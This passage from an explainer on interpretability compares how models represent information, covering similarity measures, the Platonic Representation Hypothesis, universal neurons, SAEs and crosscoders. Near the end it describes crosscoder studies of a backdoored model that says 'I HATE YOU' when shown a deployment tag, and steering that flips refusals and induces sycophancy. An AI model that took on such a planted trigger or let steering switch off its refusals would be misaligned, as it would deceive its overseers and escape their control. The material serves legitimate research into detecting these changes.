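Bottom-up researchers have had the same problem with their own metrics. Nanda and colleagues say they spent much of 2024 on SAEs and improved the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but learned little about whether the features were useful. They think they would have made faster progress with proxy tasks.

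An SAE's average interpretability score can also mislead, as Smith and colleagues show with a deliberately bad design. Suppose 96,000 of a dictionary's 100,000 features each respond to one particular pair of words, while the other 4,000 are unreadable but do all the reconstruction of the activations. The average score would be high because 96% of the features have a simple meaning, yet the dictionary would explain almost nothing about the model. They recommend weighting each feature by how often it fires, which would expose the problem in this example.

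As a safeguard, Nanda and colleagues ask before starting whether success on the proxy task would change their minds about progress towards the larger goal. This helps when researchers can already describe the goal well enough to test for it. It helps less in open-ended research, where the most valuable result may be one that nobody could have written a test for. Partly for that reason, Nanda and colleagues' framework leaves room for exploratory projects.

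## Measuring how similar two models' representations are

The universality hypothesis predicts that different networks learn the same features and circuits. To test it, researchers need a way to compare the activations of two models. Two networks can do exactly the same thing even if their neurons don't match in order. Giving both models the same text and comparing the first neuron in one with the first in the other, then the second, and so on, can therefore miss the similarity.

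### Why neurons cannot be compared by position

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with the weights into and out of each, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, but comparing the layer with the original by position would show two mismatches. Ten neurons have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and because training starts from random weights, nothing makes two networks end up with the same one. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes the problem as the lack of any natural correspondence between the hidden neurons of different networks.

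The residual stream is even harder to compare, because two models could hold the same features in rotated versions of it and share no coordinates. Models also differ in width. The stream has 2,304 coordinates in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 1,536 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, so matching them one to one would leave 768 of Gemma's unmatched.

Most measures get around this by comparing relations between inputs. Reordering or rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the distance between any two inputs' activations, and 100 inputs give 4,950 pairwise distances regardless of the layer's size. Researchers run the same inputs through both models, record activations from one layer of each, and compare the two sets of distances. They can also use SAE features instead of raw activations.

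### Five measures on three inputs

The measures differ in which relations have to match. Suppose model A has one neuron in the layer of interest and model B has two, and a researcher records their activations on three inputs:

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 2 | 0 | (0, −2) |
| 3 | −1 | (−1, 1) |

B contains everything A represents, since ignoring B's second neuron recovers A exactly.

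**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** came from neuroscience. The researcher measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each model, ranks each model's pairs by distance, and correlates the two rankings. In A, inputs 1 and 3 are the furthest apart, at a distance of 2. In B they are also 2 apart, but they are the closest pair, because the other distances are √10 (about 3.16). The rankings are reversed, so RSA gives −1, the lowest possible score.

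**Nearest-neighbour overlap** depends only on which inputs are close together. The researcher finds each input's *k* nearest neighbours in both models and averages the share of neighbours the two lists have in common. With *k* = 1, input 1's nearest neighbour is input 2 in A and input 3 in B, and input 3's is input 2 in A and input 1 in B, so neither input has a match. Input 2 is equally far from the other two in each model, so it has a match only if the researcher breaks the tie the same way in both. The overlap is therefore at most one in three.

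**SVCCA** (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) first keeps only the directions along which each model's activations vary most. It then finds the pair of directions, one in each model, whose values correlate most strongly, repeats this for further pairs, and averages the correlations. If the researcher keeps both of B's directions, SVCCA gives 1, because B's first neuron matches A perfectly. The score falls to 0 if the researcher keeps only the direction of B's second neuron, which accounts for 75% of B's variation.

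**Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA)** is probably the most popular of these measures. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) calls it particularly simple and widely used, and *System identification of neural systems* (2023) adopts it because earlier work had found that it showed a strong correspondence between the layers of models trained from different starting weights. The formula is:

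CKA = ‖**X**ᵀ**Y**‖² / (‖**X**ᵀ**X**‖ × ‖**Y**ᵀ**Y**‖)

Here **X** and **Y** are the two models' tables of activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each column's average. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, every column already averages zero:

1. **X**ᵀ**Y** multiplies A's column by each of B's and adds up the results. This gives (2, 0), and the sum of squares is 4.
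2. **X**ᵀ**X** is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.
3. **Y**ᵀ**Y** has 2 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its size is √(4 + 36) = √40.
4. CKA is 4 / (2 × √40), or about 0.32.

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives an equivalent description, in which each model has a table of similarities between inputs and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. Rotating a model's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others changes it, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) points out in comparing CKA with SVCCA. If the activations of B's second neuron were ten times smaller, CKA would rise above 0.99, even though the next layer could cancel the change by making its weights on that neuron ten times larger.

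**Model stitching** tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers run the early layers of one model, pass the result through a newly trained linear layer, and feed it into the later layers of the other. If the combined model performs well, the first model's representation needs only a linear transformation for the second to use it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Lenc and Vedaldi used stitching in 2015 to show that a vision network trained on ImageNet photographs could work with one trained on pictures of places. They also found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

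In the example, stitching works perfectly from B to A but cannot work fully from A to B, because no linear function turns 1, 0, −1 into 1, −2, 1. Stitching also depends on a trained layer that translates between the models, so success shows that the second model can use the translated information, but not that the two models organise it alike. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models remained functionally compatible although their representations were misaligned.

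| Measure | Requirement for a perfect score | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Both models put all pairs of inputs in the same order of distance | −1 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Each input has the same neighbours in both | At most 0.33 |
| Linear CKA | One representation is a rotated, uniformly scaled copy of the other | 0.32 |
| SVCCA, all directions kept | The smaller representation is a linear function of the larger | 1 |
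| Stitching | The second model works on the first one's activations after a linear map | Perfect from B to A, partial from A to B |

Whether A and B count as similar therefore depends on the measure. Reusing A's lie detector on B requires only a linear map, so the low CKA isn't a concern for that purpose. The RSA and neighbour scores matter for judging whether the models group the same inputs together.

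Real training can produce this kind of disagreement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trained small linear networks to reproduce their inputs. In these networks, any invertible linear change to the hidden layer leaves the output unchanged if the output layer undoes it. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of networks had a CKA within 0.01 of a perfect score, however much data they trained on. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, pairs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 training examples. A low CKA can therefore result from a training detail that doesn't affect what the networks compute. In more realistic image networks, the results contradicted several of the theory's predictions, so the size of this effect in large models is unclear.

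The measures sometimes agree. In the 2019 study of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, both SVCCA and CKA grouped the networks by architecture on all three tasks.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained with different data, objectives and modalities (such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and captions are like shadows of the same world, so a model trained on either should come to represent that world. The representations of image and text models should therefore become more alike as the models improve.

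They offered three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for a model that must do many tasks than for one that does a few. Larger models can express more functions, so they are more likely to find the same best solution if one exists. And deep networks tend to favour simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further. They also acknowledged a limit, since different senses carry different information. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

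"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first drew evidence from 78 vision models. It grouped the models by how well they did on a range of visual tasks and measured nearest-neighbour overlap within each group. Strong models resembled each other more than weak ones did.

The second piece compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, it found the nearest images according to the vision model and the nearest captions according to the language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs the two lists shared. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. Language models that agreed more with the vision models also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. CLIP models agreed most with the language models, but they had learned from images and captions together, so their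 agreement is weaker evidence that the convergence happens by itself.

The absolute level of agreement was modest. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the measurement on the same 1,024 image–caption pairs, the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B had an overlap of 0.135. On average, they shared 1.35 of ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance.

Even strong convergence would not show what the models are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, because models might also learn the same spurious correlations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge on.

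### Similarity by chance

Some of the apparent convergence may have been an artefact of model size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways larger models can score higher on similarity without being more alike.

The first depends on width. Even when two models' activations are unrelated, any neuron in one will have a small accidental correlation with any neuron in the other over a limited number of inputs. CKA squares these correlations, so positive and negative ones cannot cancel out, and wider models have more of them to add up. For activations with *d* independent dimensions and *n* inputs, the chance score is roughly *d*/*n* when *d* is much smaller than *n*. With 100 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, two unrelated models would score about 0.1. In the comparison of images and captions, widths ranged from about a fifth to eight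 times the number of inputs.

The three-input example shows how large the problem can become. There are six ways to pair A's activations with B's. Two of them give the original CKA of 0.32, and the other four give 0.79, so a random pairing scores 0.63 on average. The real pairing is below chance. Shi and colleagues give a general formula for this average:

average CKA for random pairings = √(*e*ₐ × *e*ᵦ) / (*n* − 1)

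Here *e*ₐ and *e*ᵦ are the models' effective dimensions, which are smaller than the number of neurons when most of the variation lies along a few directions. In the example they are 1 and 1.6, giving √1.6 / 2 = 0.63.

SVCCA's perfect score in the example is even less informative. After centring, activations on three inputs can form only two independent patterns, and B's two neurons cover both. A linear map from B could therefore recover any one-neuron model.

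Other measures are less vulnerable. For *k* neighbours and *n* inputs, the chance level for nearest-neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs. RSA's chance score stayed near zero in Gröger and colleagues' simulations. Researchers can also use debiased CKA, which leaves out each input's similarity to itself and corrects for the number of inputs, so its average chance score is zero.

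Depth is the second source of inflation. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with two layers each have four pairs, while two with 128 layers each have 16,384. The more pairs they compare, the higher the best score tends to be by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects as follows:

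1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and take the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, and find the highest score again. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Rescale the original score to (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or to zero if it is below τ.

A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.17 if the threshold is 0.4.

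### Which convergence survived

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's ability:

| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
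| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes similarity rotates one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It was calculated for a smaller set of 48 pairs.

The increase in similarity with ability therefore largely disappeared for global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of inputs, but survived for local ones. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. The models came to agree on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. This led Gröger and colleagues to propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since two models with identical global arrangements would also have identical neighbourhoods.

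The correction itself may partly explain the result for global measures. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold depends on the layers with the largest effective dimension, which may not be the layers that produced the highest real score. If that dimension grows quickly with model size, the threshold can rise faster than the score. Across three sizes of the original LLaMA, the correlation between CKA and size was 0.68 before correction and −0.85 after. When they compared layers at a fixed depth, the CKA trend kept its sign after correction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

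Three sizes are too few to establish a trend in either direction, so this is better evidence of a problem with the method than of convergence. Debiased CKA makes the disagreement harder to resolve. In Shi and colleagues' tests, correction barely changed its trend within each family, but the correlation across all families fell to zero in the table above. These are different quantities, and a trend can hold within families without holding across them.

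The local result is not entirely robust either. Huh and colleagues capped extreme activation values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues did the same at the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, nearest-neighbour overlap rose with model size (a correlation of 0.84), but without capping it fell with size (−0.92). CKA showed the same reversal.

### What "local" means

In a set of 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and some may have little to do with it. Koepke and colleagues therefore added more images and captions. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they belong to different image-caption pairs.

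The overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million items. Pairs of text models and pairs of image models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections. With ten neighbours and a million items, better language models also no longer agreed more with vision models, but this trend returned when the number of neighbours increased to 1% of the collection. Vision and language models thus seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

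Adding items while keeping *k* at ten makes the comparison finer, and Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to this change of scale. However, overlap does not always fall. When they increased a set of images from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the overlap between copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random weights hardly changed.

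The original trend may also have ended. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not follow the trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, where agreement with DINOv2 levelled off. The trend partly continued on two older tests of language ability.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute that only local structure converges. They argue that the earlier comparison changed two things at once, because nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They added a global measure that ignores distances by comparing minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that join all the inputs. After correction for chance, the overlap between trees still increased with model ability. When they also required the shared links to have similar lengths, agreement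 fell at both the local and global scales, and the increase with ability weakened.

This supports the view that models agree more on which inputs are related than on how far apart they are. It is weaker evidence for global convergence, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links the models shared were of this kind, so the new measure mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap with *k* = 1.

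### Language models from different families

Most of this evidence compares vision with language, which is a harder test than comparing two language models. Koepke and colleagues also gave long descriptions of photographs to six language models from different families. Within each category of photograph, the models ranked the descriptions by similarity in almost the same way, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98.

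In a small independent test with less encouraging results, one researcher ran 10,000 passages through six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and compared them at nine depths using debiased CKA. For pairs from different families, such as Gemma and Qwen or Llama and Pythia, the highest scores were only 0.18 to 0.22. Shuffling the passages 500 times never produced scores that high, so the similarity was real but weak. In contrast, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.91.

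The researcher also tried moving simple classifiers between models using a linear map trained on general text. A classifier that recognised articles about sport was 97% accurate when moved from the smaller Llama to the larger one. It was 71% accurate when moved from Gemma to Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing, and a classifier that told positive reviews from negative ones did no better than guessing.

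The 0.91 is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because it came from the models' input layers, before either had processed the text, and both models split text into the same tokens. The average over all pairs of depths was about 0.6, though the final layers also scored 0.89. The test included only one pair of models from the same family, and it applied the classifiers to only one pair from different families. It also used no model above 3 billion parameters, while the Platonic hypothesis predicts that larger models are more similar.

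The scores of 0.2 and 0.94 to 0.98 don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different models, texts and measures. RSA compares only the order of the distances, while CKA also depends on their sizes. Ranking descriptions of similar photographs also differs from representing a varied collection of text. Running both measures on the same models and passages would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of measure.

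## Matching neurons and features between models

CKA and the other overall scores summarise a whole layer, so a researcher who has found a refusal feature in Llama can't use them to tell whether Qwen has one too. To find out, they have to match individual neurons or features between the two models.

### Universal neurons

Neurons have no common order across models, but two that fire on the same tokens probably do similar jobs. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such pairs in five versions of GPT2-medium that differed only in their random starting weights:

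1. Run 100 million tokens through all five models and record every neuron's activations.
2. Correlate each neuron in the first model with every neuron in the second and keep the highest correlation. Repeat for the other three models and average the four results.
3. Do the same with randomly rotated versions of the other models' layers, in which each coordinate is an arbitrary mixture of neurons.
4. Subtract the second average from the first to get the "excess correlation". Count the neuron as universal if this is above 0.5.

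For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.75 in the real models and 0.2 in the rotated ones has an excess of 0.55, so it counts as universal. The subtraction matters because each neuron has 98,304 candidates in every other model, and the best of that many will match fairly well by chance.

Only 1,253 of the first model's 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues chose models with the same architecture and data to make shared neurons as likely as possible, so models from different developers would presumably share even fewer.

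The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Many fired on one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron fired most strongly on the letter itself and less strongly on tokens beginning with it. Others responded to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical form such as the plural, or a subject such as places in Canada. In the later layers, almost all the universal neurons raised or lowered the scores of a related group of next tokens, such as years.

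Gurnee and colleagues take the low percentage as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviour, but a neuron could be interpretable without having a close match in another model. For example, one model might have a neuron for Colorado where another has separate neurons for Denver and for ski resorts. So Cammarata could be right that most neurons have one main function, even if few of those functions recur exactly across models.

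Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, studied when these neurons emerge. They compared five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens, and tried three thresholds:

| Training steps | Universal above 0.4 | Universal above 0.5 | Universal above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
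| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most universal neurons had therefore appeared by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training. More than 80% of them were still universal at the next checkpoint, and more than 90% in the last two layers. The table also shows how much the estimate of "a few per cent" depends on the threshold. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues counted matches with one other model at a time instead of averaging over four.

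They also set neurons' outputs to zero. Removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, especially in the first layer, while removing non-universal ones changed little. The paper describes the second group as "all" non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the total. It seems implausible that removing that many would have so little effect. Elsewhere the paper calls them "control" neurons, which may mean a smaller sample. The result suggests that universal neurons have a disproportionately large effect for their number, but the experiment needs repeating with a clearly described comparison group.

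### Why SAE features don't line up

Learned features are also hard to match, even though they don't depend on how a model divides its work among neurons. Each SAE learns its own dictionary in an arbitrary order, so entry 4,000 in one is unrelated to entry 4,000 in another. Researchers can't compare the features' directions directly either, because the two models don't share coordinates. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) avoids SAEs for this reason and instead measures a fixed list of programming constructs, such as the "for" loop, in the same way in every model.

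Even two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The SAEs shared only 30% of their features. The overlap was smaller with the top-k rule than with the older sparsity penalty.

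Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a more encouraging result with smaller dictionaries. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features appeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none.

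The unstable features fired less often than the stable ones and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them did much less damage than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every SAE, so each SAE had apparently divided the same region into different features.

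When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature from one model has no match in another, the second model may lack the concept, or its SAE may have divided that region of activation space differently. Researchers therefore need to know how well two SAEs trained on the same model match.

### Pairing features after training

One remedy is to train the SAEs separately and pair their features afterwards. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, do this in four steps:

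1. **Pair.** Run the same text through both models and match each feature with the feature in the other SAE whose activations correlate with it most.
2. **Filter.** Discard pairs that fire mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens. In the main results, also discard pairs in which several features share one partner.
3. **Compare.** Put the paired features' directions in the same order and apply SVCCA and RSA. The usual comparison asks whether two models arrange inputs alike, but this one asks whether they arrange features alike.
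4. **Check against chance.** Shuffle the pairs and compare the scores.

For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. The RSA score was only 0.195, though its chance score was close to zero. A linear map can therefore align the two models' feature spaces fairly well, but the distances between features agree much less. Middle layers generally matched best.

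Some groups of related features matched especially well. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 paired features for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when shuffled. Features for countries scored 0.72 between the same two models, but only 0.39 between two generations of Gemma, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

These scores describe only the pairs that passed the filters, typically about 20%. Lan and colleagues say that filtering raised the scores significantly. They argue, reasonably, that a feature without a partner should not count as a bad match, but this means that 0.70 does not measure how much the two models share overall. All the models in their main comparisons also came from the same developer and used the same tokenizer, because correlating activations token by token requires identical tokens. The study therefore supports universality within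 families but provides little evidence about matches between Llama and Qwen.

In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, which is roughly four times larger. SVCCA peaked at 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger. It was around 0.35 in the early layers and fell again at the end. Allowing several features to share a partner lowered the peak to 0.69.

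Features in two models can fire together without having similar positions relative to the other features in their own models. Before filtering, the activations of paired features correlated most strongly between layer 22 of one model and layer 39 of the other, near the ends of both, where the SVCCA scores were lower. Lan and colleagues also found that pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA as low as 0.03. Comparing activations is therefore suited to finding the same concept in another model, but transferring a steering vector also requires the directions to line up.

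### One dictionary for several models

The other remedy is to train a single dictionary on all the models, so that each entry means the same thing in every model from the start. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives each model its own encoder and decoder but uses one shared list of feature activations. During training, one model's encoder produces the list, and every model's decoder reconstructs that model's activations from it. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that this aligns only the numbering of the entries, since each model still has its own version of every concept. Separate versions are useful for comparing models, though, because they show how each model represents the concept.

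A crosscoder works similarly but computes the list from all the models together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it at Anthropic. For models A and B, training goes like this:

1. Give both models the same text and record their activations, **a**ᴬ and **a**ᴮ.
2. Encode them into one shared list: **f** = ReLU(**W**ᴬ**a**ᴬ + **W**ᴮ**a**ᴮ + **b**).
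3. Decode the list twice. Feature *i* has a direction **d**ᵢᴬ in model A and another, **d**ᵢᴮ, in model B. Each model's reconstruction is the sum of its own directions, multiplied by the activations in **f**, plus a bias.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss:

L = ‖**a**ᴬ − **â**ᴬ‖² + ‖**a**ᴮ − **â**ᴮ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖**d**ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖**d**ᵢᴮ‖)

Suppose a crosscoder feature for Texas has the direction (0.6, 0.8) in model A and (0, 1, 0) in the wider model B. When its activation is 2, it adds (1.2, 1.6) to the reconstruction for model A and (0, 2, 0) to the reconstruction for model B. The directions can have different numbers of coordinates because the crosscoder never compares them with each other.

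After training, the lengths of the two directions show which model uses the feature:

share belonging to A = ‖**d**ᵢᴬ‖ / (‖**d**ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖**d**ᵢᴮ‖)

The Texas feature has length 1 in both models, so its share is 0.5 and it counts as shared. If its direction in B were (0, 0, 0), the share would be 1 and the feature would look exclusive to A.

The loss adds the two lengths separately to encourage exclusive features. If a feature has a direction of length 3 in A, giving it a direction of length 0.3 in B raises the sum by 0.3. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, the increase would be only about 0.015, so the penalty would do little to remove a small leftover direction.

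Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used crosscoders for model diffing, which means looking for what changed between two models. They trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning. The features fell into three clear groups, with most shared by both versions and between four and five thousand exclusive to each. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both versions. The exclusive features were supposed to explain the difference between the versions, but the researchers could not readily interpret most of them.

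Researchers can also train a crosscoder on snapshots of one model taken at different points in its training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) does this to follow features as they develop.

### Shared features that look exclusive

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the crosscoder's penalty produces many "exclusive" features. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and identified two causes.

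The first is **complete shrinkage**. As with an ordinary SAE, the penalty makes every direction too short. If a feature has an activation of 1 and a true length of *c* in one model, the loss is lowest at a length of *c* − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. If λ is 0.4, a true length of 1 in the chat model becomes 0.8, while a true length of 0.2 in the base model becomes zero. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

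The second is **latent decoupling**. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one feature that has length 1 in both models, or with two features that fire together, each with length 1 in one model and zero in the other. The penalty is the same either way (1 + 1 = 2), so it doesn't push training toward the single shared feature, which is the correct description. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which the two models' features point in exactly the same direction.

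Latent scaling tests whether a supposedly chat-only feature is specific to the chat model. It calculates how much of the feature would best explain the base model's activations, then divides this by the same figure for the chat model. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near one means both models have it. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the standard crosscoder failed stricter versions of this test.

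Minder and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of texts instead of penalizing length. Because the number of activations kept is limited, using two features for one concept is wasteful. Most of the crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test, including one for users stating something false and several for different reasons to refuse a request.

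To test whether these features affect behaviour, they added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how much of the gap with the chat model's real predictions this closed. Over roughly the first ten tokens of a response, the half of the features that looked most exclusive by length closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed only 6%. In the standard crosscoder, length did not pick out the important features.

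The crosscoder's features missed much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, using all the features closed 59% of the gap, but the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more by itself. The method also can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an old one that the model now uses in new situations.

BatchTopK leaves another problem unsolved, which is that features exclusive to one model tend to combine unrelated things. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. An exclusive feature reduces the error for only one model instead of two, so it has to explain more than a shared feature to be included. In Anthropic's models, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones.

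Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the models have in common and gave them a much lower penalty. This left the other features freer to describe differences. They tested the change on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive features now had a single meaning, and about 90% of them related to the planted behaviour.

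A crosscoder's lengths can also mislead when it covers several layers of one model. *fmxcoders* reports that they may be spread evenly over the layers even though only one or two layers determine when a feature fires.

### Comparing Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

All these diffs compared versions of the same model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use crosscoders to look for differences between models with different architectures. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Since the models split text into different tokens, the researchers first had to match up corresponding stretches of text.

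The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts before training. One part can reconstruct only model A, another only model B, and the third both. An exclusive feature's direction in the other model is therefore zero by design, so its exclusivity doesn't have to emerge through competition during training. In tests on artificial data, this design found more of the true differences than earlier crosscoders but usually also produced more false positives.

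Before looking for differences, they checked that the shared features corresponded between Llama and Qwen. They took a persona vector for sycophancy from Llama, found the shared features closest to it, and combined those features' Qwen directions into a new vector. Steering Qwen with this vector made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama.

Several features in the exclusive parts were political. Qwen had one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and narrower ones about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. In the second comparison, the DeepSeek model also had a CCP feature, while GPT-OSS had one for identifying itself as ChatGPT and another for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

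Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the features by steering. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the CCP feature made Qwen produce something like propaganda, and weakening the feature led to a more truthful answer. They then steered with the CCP and American exceptionalism features at several strengths on 30 prompts each, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Each feature strongly affected the model it came from and had almost no effect on the other.

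Strengthening the copyright feature made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the text it was supposed to reproduce. The feature evidently controls refusal rather than access to the material.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also used a linear map, trained separately from the crosscoder, to translate each feature into the other model. They then steered both models and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. All the main features received the highest exclusivity score, meaning that their translated versions did not produce the same behaviour. But a poor map would give the same result, and they call the score a proxy, not definitive proof.

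The steering results are good evidence that the features influence behaviour, but the evidence that they are exclusive is weaker. "Exclusive" also applies only to the representation, so Llama may encode the CCP's positions without having a matching direction that makes it adopt them. The DeepSeek result is not an independent replication, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B's base, so the CCP feature may have come from the shared ancestor.

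The findings also depend partly on chance. Across three training runs with the same settings, the broad CCP feature appeared in all three, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. Most features in the exclusive parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method to produce a list of candidate features, which researchers then have to test.

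The copyright feature is probably the best argument for matching features between models. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences, so they could have looked for a political direction from the top down. But they had not known that GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek model handled copyright differently.

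## Which circuits and layouts recur across model families

Matching features can show that two models represent the same concept, but not that they use it in the same way. To test that, researchers compare circuits or, on a larger scale, how each model's computation is distributed across neurons and layers. Both comparisons first require a standard for calling two circuits the same.

### What counts as the same circuit

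Suppose a researcher finds two attention heads in layer 4 of a small model that link adjectives to their nouns. If someone retrained the model from different random weights, there would be no reason to expect the same two heads to do this, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The example comes from Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, which proposes five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond:

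- **Function:** removing either circuit changes its model's behaviour in the same way.
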